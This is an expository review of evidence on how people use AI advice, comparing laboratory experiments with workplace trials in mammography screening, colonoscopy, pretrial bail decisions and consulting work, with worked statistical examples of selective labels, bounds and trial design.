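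*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a question about cooperation. In these games, everyone benefits if all players contribute to a common fund, but each player is tempted to let the others pay. The researchers varied 14 features across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Letting players punish one another increased contributions consistently, but its effect on overall earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

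The features also interacted. For example, whether punishment worked better in longer games depended on whether players could communicate. An experiment with a single setting could therefore have found either that punishment helps or that it harms. The researchers' models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople and experts did, so the variation was at least partly systematic. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) calls this work the first empirical demonstration of the method. It also quotes Almaatouq's warning of a large gap between such games and real settings.

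Critics doubt that the method is needed or feasible, and Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) respond to many of them in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. Kellen and colleagues argue that ordinary experiments have built up solid knowledge in fields such as memory research, and that conflicting results may come from different phenomena. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that isolated experiments are bad at showing where one phenomenon ends and another begins. The two meta-analyses support this reply, since hundreds of experiments have left it unclear when explanations help.

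Other critics ask who chooses the features. Olsson and Galesic warn that a list drawn from past studies will inherit those studies' biases, and Primbs and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes a result could blame a missing feature. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that researchers can add a feature when apparently identical experiments give different results, and drop one that makes no difference. They also welcome proposals for rival researchers to agree on the list in advance. In *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise*, Vandekerckhove argues that experiments become comparable only through theories that connect them. This seems right for AI advice, where an "explanation" can be a highlighted word or a page of argument, and a yes-or-no feature would treat the two as the same.

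Mandel makes the more basic objection that behaviour may depend so heavily on context, including the date, that no result carries over to new conditions. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that an integrative experiment would at least reveal such a limit. The problem is especially serious for research on AI, because the systems may change before the researchers publish. A model of the results is more likely to hold for later systems if it describes each AI by its accuracy and how far its errors overlap with people's, rather than by its name, because researchers can measure both for every new system.

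## How laboratory conditions differ from workplaces

Most experiments on AI advice take place online or in a laboratory, so applying their results to a hospital or an office assumes that people behave much the same way there. Researchers can test this assumption directly by giving the same people the same cases in both settings. They have done this several times with mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women for cancer.

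### The same mammograms in two settings

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. The radiologists had to decide which women to call back for more tests. They performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory.

In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 of their own cases under test conditions. Three scored significantly higher than they had in the clinic, and none scored significantly lower.

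Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had software to mark suspicious areas in the clinic but not in the laboratory, so the laboratory lacked a tool as well as real patients. In their own study, Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in both settings.

However, their own comparison is probably biased towards higher test scores. They aimed to test each reader on ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinic score on those cancers at about 50%. Some of the misses must have been due to bad luck, so regression to the mean could raise the test scores even if the setting made no difference.

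Soh and colleagues also measured how closely readers' two ratings of the same case agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. When earlier images were available, agreement between clinic and test was about 0.72. Agreement was only slightly higher, at 0.77, among other readers who took the same test twice, so a test reflects fairly well how a group of readers rates cases in the clinic.

Performance in a laboratory test is a poorer guide to how individuals perform at work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study of 27 US radiologists in which those who cleared more healthy women in the clinic also tended to do so in a test (a correlation of 0.41). The study found no such link for the share of cancers they caught, partly because clinic records contain few cancers. If seven women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees 14 cases, and luck alone can shift the year's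 detection rate by 20 percentage points.

Where people take a test seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 335 Australian radiologists who took tests either at workshops or in their own clinics, and finds no overall difference between the two groups. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but the result suggests looking for other differences between tests and everyday work.

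### Rare cases

One difference is how often the target of a search appears. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

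| | Daily work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women called back | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their daily work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in daily work was the main reason, because people who seldom find a target become less ready to report one and stop searching sooner. The settings also differed in other ways. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists missed more cancers when they thought the patients were real.

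It would be very hard to compare laboratories and clinics at the same cancer rate. A laboratory session with 50 cancers at a rate of 1% would need 5,000 mammograms, and a clinic could not raise its rate to 50% without the radiologists noticing.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation. According to signal detection theory, it should mainly make people less willing to report cancer. The radiologists' response bias did move in that direction, from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in daily work, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, also fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, this fall could be due to chance, or something else about daily work, such as interruptions, could have made the radiologists less accurate.

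Test sets with many cancers also distort comparisons between people and AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* notes that people who know a set contains many cancers may call back more women than usual, while an AI is unlikely to change its behaviour.

AI prompts may also change the effect of target rarity. In a laboratory study, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) gave people computer prompts while they searched mammograms for rare targets. People were more likely to get a mass wrong if it lay outside the area the computer had marked. But when people with prompts searched for several kinds of target, rarity no longer had a detectable effect.

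An alert is also less likely to be correct when cancer is rarer, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose an AI gives an alert for 90% of scans with cancer and 10% of scans without it. The table shows what happens with 10,000 scans.

| | 50% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alerts | 500 | 990 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 90% | 8% |
| Chance that no alert is right | 90% | 99.9% |

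In the laboratory, accepting every alert is a reasonable policy. In screening, it would mean calling back 12 women for each cancer found.

Now suppose a radiologist checks every alert, accepting 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 80% of the false ones. In the laboratory, they reject 450 correct alerts and 400 false ones, so accuracy falls from the AI's 90% to 89.5%. In screening, the same radiologist, with the same skill, rejects 9 correct alerts and 792 false ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 97.8%.

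A hospital would also have to decide whether avoiding 88 false alarms is worth missing one cancer. The results from Evans and colleagues suggest that the radiologist would behave differently in the two settings. If cancers were rare, the radiologist might reject more alerts, both correct and false.

An AI's accuracy can also change between a test set and daily use. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* measures how often a chest X-ray system rated a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. The figure was 94% on a test set but 84% on 4,752 X-rays from routine practice. A lower share of abnormal images in routine practice cannot by itself explain the drop, because the measure does not depend on that share. The routine cases may have been harder, or their labels less reliable, since each label came from a single radiologist's report.

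### Lay participants and professionals

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, but the choice of participants appears to affect the results. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. This analysis was exploratory, and the crowdworkers may have had different tasks, which could explain the gap.

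Within a profession, less experienced people often seem to gain more from AI. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports a study in Singapore that measured the share of cancers radiologists found with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

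The gain for consultants could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4, so they may have benefited as much as the junior residents.

Crowdworkers gain less from AI than we would expect from their inexperience alone. This suggests that effort also matters, or that people need some knowledge of a task to recognise good advice. In either case, a crowdworker is not a good substitute for a junior radiologist, even though both are novices compared with a consultant.

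### Stakes and accountability

People in online experiments usually have little to lose from a mistake, and nobody asks them to justify their decisions. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer paid more, so higher stakes at work may make people check more carefully. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study still missed nearly a third of the planted cancers, despite high stakes.

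Accountability can make people use advice less, even when following it would help them. The freelancers in Almog's image experiment earned $10 and had a chance of a second job at $20. They switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their use of it was private, and on 26.2% when an evaluator could see how often they switched. Freelancers whose switching was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but did not make them more accurate or get better at choosing when to switch.

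Almog told everyone that the evaluator would look for the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same kind of help, so workers had no obvious reason to hide their use of the AI. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their strong work records did not make them more willing to be seen using it either.

The workers may have been right to worry. Almog later rehired some of them to rate one another and paid them based only on how accurate their eventual partner was. They still penalised a worker slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three extra times than for giving one wrong answer.

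Private answers in a laboratory may overstate how readily people will follow AI when colleagues or managers can see what they do. Private answers could also understate this, because a doctor who expects criticism for overruling an AI that turns out to be right may follow it more often at work than in private.

### Information, colleagues and time

At work, people often know things that the AI does not, but Guerdan and colleagues note that experiments have rarely studied this situation. Radiologists, for example, can usually compare a mammogram with a woman's earlier ones. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* summarises earlier studies, most of which found that this comparison reduces false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists find. In the study by Soh and colleagues, agreement between test and clinical performance was lowest, at 0.69,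 for readers who did not get the earlier images. An experiment that leaves these images out may therefore lead radiologists to raise more false alarms than they would at work, which would give an AI more errors to correct.

People at work can also consult colleagues, who may treat an AI's warning differently from a person's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) studied a screening programme in which radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms before deciding whom to call back. Among the women they called back, those flagged by the AI were more likely to have cancer than those flagged by a radiologist. BioWorld, a news service, reports that the radiologists trusted their own and their colleagues' judgement far more than the AI's.

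That could explain the result, because a larger share of the women a group calls back will have cancer if the group demands stronger evidence before acting on an AI's warning. But the same pattern would appear if the AI's warnings were more accurate and the group treated all warnings alike. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the women who were not called back had cancer. Researchers cannot study this kind of group decision in an experiment with one participant at a screen.

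There is less evidence on workload. Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, tested 22 UK radiographers on 60 mammograms. The share of cancers they found was related to how many mammograms they usually read each week and their usual session length. The sample was small, so other differences between the radiographers could explain these links.

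Time pressure can also change whether someone should follow an AI's prediction. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time after studying a case for four minutes but only 75% of the time after one minute, and an AI is right 80% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, they should rely on their own judgement when they have four minutes and follow the AI when they have only one. An experiment without a time limit would cover only the four-minute case, so its results might make following the AI on a busy day look like over-reliance.

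Researchers can include some of these pressures by putting test cases into people's normal work. In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, researchers returned CT scans from 2019 and 2020 to the daily workload of the junior radiologists who had first read them, this time with AI. This keeps the cases and the people the same and includes ordinary interruptions. But the second reading took place in 2024, so any improvement may be partly due to the radiologists' several additional years of experience.

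### Learning and loss of skill

A typical experiment ends before people have had much chance to learn how to use the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and did not tell people the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

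Feedback may matter most when the AI also explains its answers. With explanations, human-AI combinations scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the person and the AI alone when people got feedback, and 0.31 below when they didn't. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, and the confidence interval for the difference reaches down to zero. Still, it makes sense that people need to learn the right answers before they can tell which explanations to believe.

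People do not always get better at using AI advice with practice, though. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants accepted more wrong advice as the session went on, and they got no feedback that could have corrected this. Feedback is also slow in many workplaces. A radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer until the woman's next screening, if at all.

<br>

Months of using AI could also weaken people's ability to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found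 at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

A fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in the patients, the season or the centres could also have caused the fall.

A newer Norwegian study gives a rough idea of how much the mix of patients would have to change. Doctors found larger polyps in 56% of patients who came for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If the Polish rates differed by as much, the share of follow-up patients would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points to explain the whole drop. That seems unlikely, and the drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but several smaller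 changes could have added up.

The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
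| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access to it, neither group differed significantly from its baseline when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about 5 points. They also showed no detectable benefit from the AI while using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have affected these results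 too.

AI might help beginners build skills that last. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. With only six people, the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in each group. A stronger study would randomly assign many doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

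### The case for artificial tasks

Despite these differences, artificial tasks such as counting jellybeans or solving mazes can be useful to study, because a mechanism may carry over to a workplace even if the size of its effect does not. Lai and colleagues point out that laypeople can do artificial tasks easily and that researchers can control other influences on the results, although the findings may not apply to real uses. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly distinguishes laboratory experiments, which isolate mechanisms, from field experiments, which capture behaviour at work.

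For example, psychologists found in laboratories that non-experts miss more targets when targets are rare, and Evans and colleagues then found the same pattern among specialists looking for cancer in a hospital. Nobody could have used the laboratory results to predict how many cancers the hospital's radiologists would miss, but the results correctly indicated what kind of mistake to look for.

In Almog's work, online participants followed the AI less when others could see their choices, even though the impression they made had no effect on their pay. Freelancers in a real job did the same when future work was at stake.

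Two successes do not show that laboratory mechanisms usually carry over to workplaces, particularly since people are more likely to remember successes. Researchers would get better evidence by predicting what a mechanism will do in a workplace, then changing the suspected cause there and measuring the intermediate steps as well as the final result. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, argue that explanations reduce over-reliance by making advice easier to check. If that is also true in a hospital, explanations should help doctors check the AI faster, and should help most in cases that are otherwise slow to check. If doctors became more accurate but checking took just as long, something else would probably be responsible.

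Even when people behave the same way in both settings, the effect on accuracy can reverse, as with the radiologist whose checks lowered accuracy in the laboratory and raised it in screening. Experiments would therefore be more useful to hospitals if they reported how often people accept correct alerts and how often they accept false ones, as well as overall accuracy. A hospital could then combine those figures with its own cancer rate. Because people also behave differently when cancers are rare, researchers would need to measure the figures at more than one cancer rate.

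## Trials in real workplaces

A hospital or court can run a randomised trial in its staff's everyday work to find out whether an AI helps them. The cases, deadlines and consequences are real, but the organisers have less control than in a laboratory. They first have to decide what to randomise.

| Unit | What randomising it protects against | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | Differences in skill, since everyone works both with and without the AI | Workers may apply what they learn from the AI to cases without it |
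| Workers | That kind of carry-over | Colleagues may share the AI's answers |
| Teams | Sharing within a team | Fewer units to compare |
| Sites | Sharing across a whole workplace | Very few units, which may serve different people |
| Periods, such as alternate weeks | Lasting differences between sites | Habits from one period may persist into the next |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how the AI's influence could spread. For example, if nurses on a ward discuss every patient, randomising individual nurses would let the AI influence the control group, so randomising wards would be better.

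Randomising larger units makes the estimate less precise, because cases handled by the same people tend to turn out alike. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per unit and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a unit. If a trial randomises 40 doctors who see 100 patients each, and ρ is only 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so the 4,000 patients give about as much precision as 1,340 independent ones.

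### When workers can ignore the AI

People at work can usually choose not to open an AI tool, or read its advice and disregard it. The safest analysis compares everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. This gives the *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of offering the AI. Dropping the people who ignored the AI would undo the randomisation, as with advice on request in the laboratory.

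Suppose offering workers an AI raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, and they open it in 40% of cases. If the offer makes no difference to cases where nobody opens the AI, the average gain in cases where they do is 2 / 0.40, or 5 points. If workers without access secretly use their own chatbot in 15% of cases, the offer raises AI use by only 25 points, and the estimate becomes 2 / 0.25, or 8 points. This estimate applies only to cases where the offer changed whether someone used an AI. It is also wrong if the offer affects accuracy in other cases, for instance because workers spend the time the AI saves on them.

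A manager deciding whether to buy the AI mostly needs the 2-point figure, while the 5- or 8-point figure matters more to someone deciding whether to encourage staff to use it.

### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

In a laboratory, the experimenter can check whether every decision was right. In workplaces, researchers often face the selective labels problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe. For example, they can later learn whether a released defendant committed a crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Randomising access to the AI does not remove the problem, because judges detain some defendants with or without it, and what those defendants would have done remains unknown.

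Researchers developed a partial solution for a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The system is much simpler than modern AI, but judging its effect poses the same problem.

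*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so the allocation was effectively random. The table shows first arrests from the first year of the trial, with the outcomes known at the time.

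| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, define the right decision by what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. Researchers can see the first kind of mistake in the data. They can't directly see the second, because some people given cash bail stay in jail, and those who pay and leave may behave differently than they would have on a signature bond.

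The method needs three main assumptions. The score must be randomly assigned, it must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's bail decision, and showing it in one case must not affect decisions in others. The argument then has three steps:

1. Mistaken releases fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases, or by about 1.1 points.
2. Random assignment makes the share of people who would commit no crime if released, S, the same in both groups, apart from chance. These people either got a signature bond or faced needless bail. Needless bail was therefore S − 52.4% without the score and S − 53.1% with it.
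3. Subtracting one from the other removes S. Needless bail fell by about 0.7 points, although nobody knows how common it was in either group.

The two kinds of mistake combined therefore fell by a little under 2 points. The margin of error for this simple comparison is about 7 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the arrested people and also found no significant improvement.

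The second and third assumptions may not hold. A judge who sees the score in half of cases may learn which records produce a high score and use that knowledge in the other half, which would make the groups more alike. The recommendations also covered supervision after release, which could change defendants' behaviour even if the bail decision stayed the same.

### What can only be bounded

Although the trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, researchers can calculate what it recommended in every case and compare that with the judge's decision. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the score recommended bail but the judge released the defendant on a signature bond, so researchers can tell from the records who was right. In the other 89, the judge required bail although the score recommended a signature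 bond, and the right answer is unknown.

If all 89 people would have committed crimes, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the score was right every time. These cases could therefore shift the difference between the judge's error rate and the score's by up to 9.4 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by also using the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, because the judge required bail against it less often in those cases (7.4%).

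The range was narrow enough to show that following the score every time would have led to more needless bail. For violent crime, the score would also have made more mistakes overall. Which system is better depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge was preferable if needless bail was at least 35% as bad as a release followed by a violent crime. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date for the judge to be preferable.

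The same method can evaluate an AI that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide the cases, and its decisions were also harsher and less accurate than the judge's. This is weak evidence about current AI because Llama 3 is old and was given only the information behind the score, while the judge also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers.

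### Whether bail would have prevented the crime

The definition of a right decision above does not depend on whether bail prevents crime. Imai and colleagues divide people into three groups: *safe* cases, who would commit no crime whether or not they were released; *preventable* cases, who would commit one only if released; and *risky* cases, who would commit one either way. If a score is useful, judges who see it should set bail more often in preventable cases and less often in safe ones.

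Nobody can tell which group a particular person belongs to. If the researchers assume that bail never makes a crime more likely, they can work out whether the score raised or lowered the use of bail in each group, but not by how much. They can also put upper and lower limits on the groups' sizes. In the cases above, between 28% and 47% of people would commit a crime if released, and between about 1% and 41% of cases are preventable.

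To get a single estimate, researchers need the stronger assumption that the data include everything relevant that influences judges' decisions. That assumption is doubtful in Dane County, where lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family, so Imai and colleagues also tested how much hidden information would change their results. They found that the score had little overall effect, with only suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

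*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial, which ran from 2017 to 2019 with two years of follow-up. The score changed decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% were given signature bonds when the score was not provided and 45% when it was. But the score did not significantly change time in jail or new crimes. New crimes followed in 27% of all cases without the score and 28% with it.

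Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the scores distinguished poorly between people of higher and lower risk, and bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of people were preventable cases. If so, even a perfect score could have lowered the rate of new crime by at most 5 percentage points. The estimate is plausible but uncertain, because the data alone allow a wide range. They also mention that prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score, which may be a further problem for the method, because a lawyer could have treated a high-risk client differently in ways that affected the client's behaviour.

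### The same score in Utah

A trial in four Utah counties is probably the strongest recent one outside medicine that checks decisions against later outcomes. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests and records whether each person was arrested or cited for a new offence within two years. The organisers randomised by defendant, so someone arrested several times stayed in the same group. Utah judges make this first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, so it is much more plausible that they had all the information the judges used.

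The judges' decisions were far harsher than the score's recommendations. In the group where judges did not have the score, it would have recommended release without bail in 66% of cases, but the judges ordered this in only 18%. In Dane County, the score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, with bail recommended in 36% of cases and required in 25%.

The reported percentages give these approximate figures for every 1,000 cases:

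| | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released without bail, no new offence | 161 | 206 |
| Released without bail, new offence | 22 | 30 |
| Not released without bail | 817 | 764 |

By the subtraction in the previous example, showing the score prevented about 45 needless bail decisions per 1,000 cases and added about 8 mistaken releases. The score therefore improved decisions unless a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as needless bail. This calculation doesn't adjust for differences between the groups. In a fuller analysis, Imai and colleagues also find that the case for showing the score generally becomes stronger as bail is treated as more harmful. Which system looks better can change when they account for the regret of detaining someone who would have been safe, and for crimes that bail would have prevented.

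Even in Utah, judges mostly followed their own judgement. When they saw the score, they released 28% of the people it recommended releasing, compared with 20% when they did not see it. In a 2026 review of AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (*Man and Machine*) conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### MASAI and cancers found between screenings

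Breast screening has a selective labels problem too, because doctors investigate only the women they call back. But doctors discover many of the mistakes later. A cancer that the readers missed may cause symptoms before the next screening, and doctors then diagnose it as an *interval cancer*.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI, Transpara, rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis of detection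 rates.

| | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Matching the standard result is still useful because AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

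Interval cancers are rare. Even a trial as large as MASAI recorded only about 82 in one group and 93 in the other. In November 2026, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a trial of that size used MASAI's design and found the same 12% reduction in interval cancers, the confidence interval would range from a reduction of about 22% to a reduction of about 1%.

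Calculating sensitivity also requires follow-up. With AI, the readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared later, which gives a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The first results, from 80,033 women, showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. They did not show how many cancers each group had missed, so sensitivity could not be calculated. A reading test can use old mammograms from women whose cancers appeared later to measure whether readers spot them, but it cannot show whether using AI in a screening programme leaves fewer women with such cancers.

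Higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have caught next time, and finding them sooner could help the women if earlier treatment works better. Some may never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity. The position paper takes the small size and early stage of most of the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, but these features do not rule out harmless cancers. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two kinds, because cancers that were only found earlier should eventually appear in the standard group too.

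### Consultants and a task that misled the AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of generative AI among professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it. The tasks were realistic, but the researchers wrote them for the experiment.

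Some consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch. Compared with those who didn't have GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

The others had to decide which of a company's three brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The researchers designed this task to have one right answer that GPT-4 tended to miss. The interviews included details that changed how to read the figures, though the spreadsheet seemed complete on its own. Consultants were right 84% of the time without AI, 70% with GPT-4, and 60% with both GPT-4 and the training. Graders rated the written arguments of people with AI more highly, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager who read only the argument might not have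 noticed the error.

GPT-4 is now several generations old and a current model might well solve this case, so the loss of 14 to 24 points is not an estimate of how AI affects consultants' work today. That loss also comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because the AI would fail. The experiment still shows why a study should include tasks that the AI gets wrong. With only the first set of tasks, it would have found large benefits and no sign that the same people would make mistakes by following the AI.

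### How the results compare with laboratory studies

Despite their professional experience, the consultants behaved much like participants given bad advice in laboratory experiments, who also did worse at tasks they could do alone. The judges gave advice less weight than their own judgement, as professionals have done in laboratory experiments, including the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But the trials cannot show that the judges were wrong to do so, and in Dane County they seem to have been right.

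MASAI is harder to compare because it tested a whole workflow. It changed the number of readers and, at the same time, gave them AI risk ratings and marks on suspicious areas. Agarwal and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from dividing cases between people and AI. Dividing the work explains MASAI's lower workload, but probably not the extra cancers found, since removing a second reader can hardly help to find more. The extra cancers were more likely found because of the AI's marks, or because radiologists took more care over mammograms with a high rating. If so, AI advice helped the radiologists in MASAI although it had no average benefit in the laboratory. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different AI systems and different kinds of X-ray. A trial could separate the explanations by giving some readers the ratings without the marks.

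Other screening trials have used different workflows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a separate third reader and the radiologists did not see its result while reading. The trial therefore did not measure how AI advice affects a radiologist's first reading.

MASAI also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether the combination achieved complementarity.

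The effects of AI tend to be smaller in the field. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains from generative AI of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. These are mostly gains in output or speed, not in the accuracy of decisions. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the researchers' choice of tasks may partly explain the gap.

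### Changing models and the limits of a trial

Workplace trials take years, and AI systems change in the meantime. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to use the same model version for the whole trial, because an update halfway through would mix two treatments. However, that version may be out of date by the time the results are published.

The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest rating to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). An update might therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers without helping much with those that radiologists miss. Only a new trial could confirm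 this, because radiologists might also respond differently to the new ratings.

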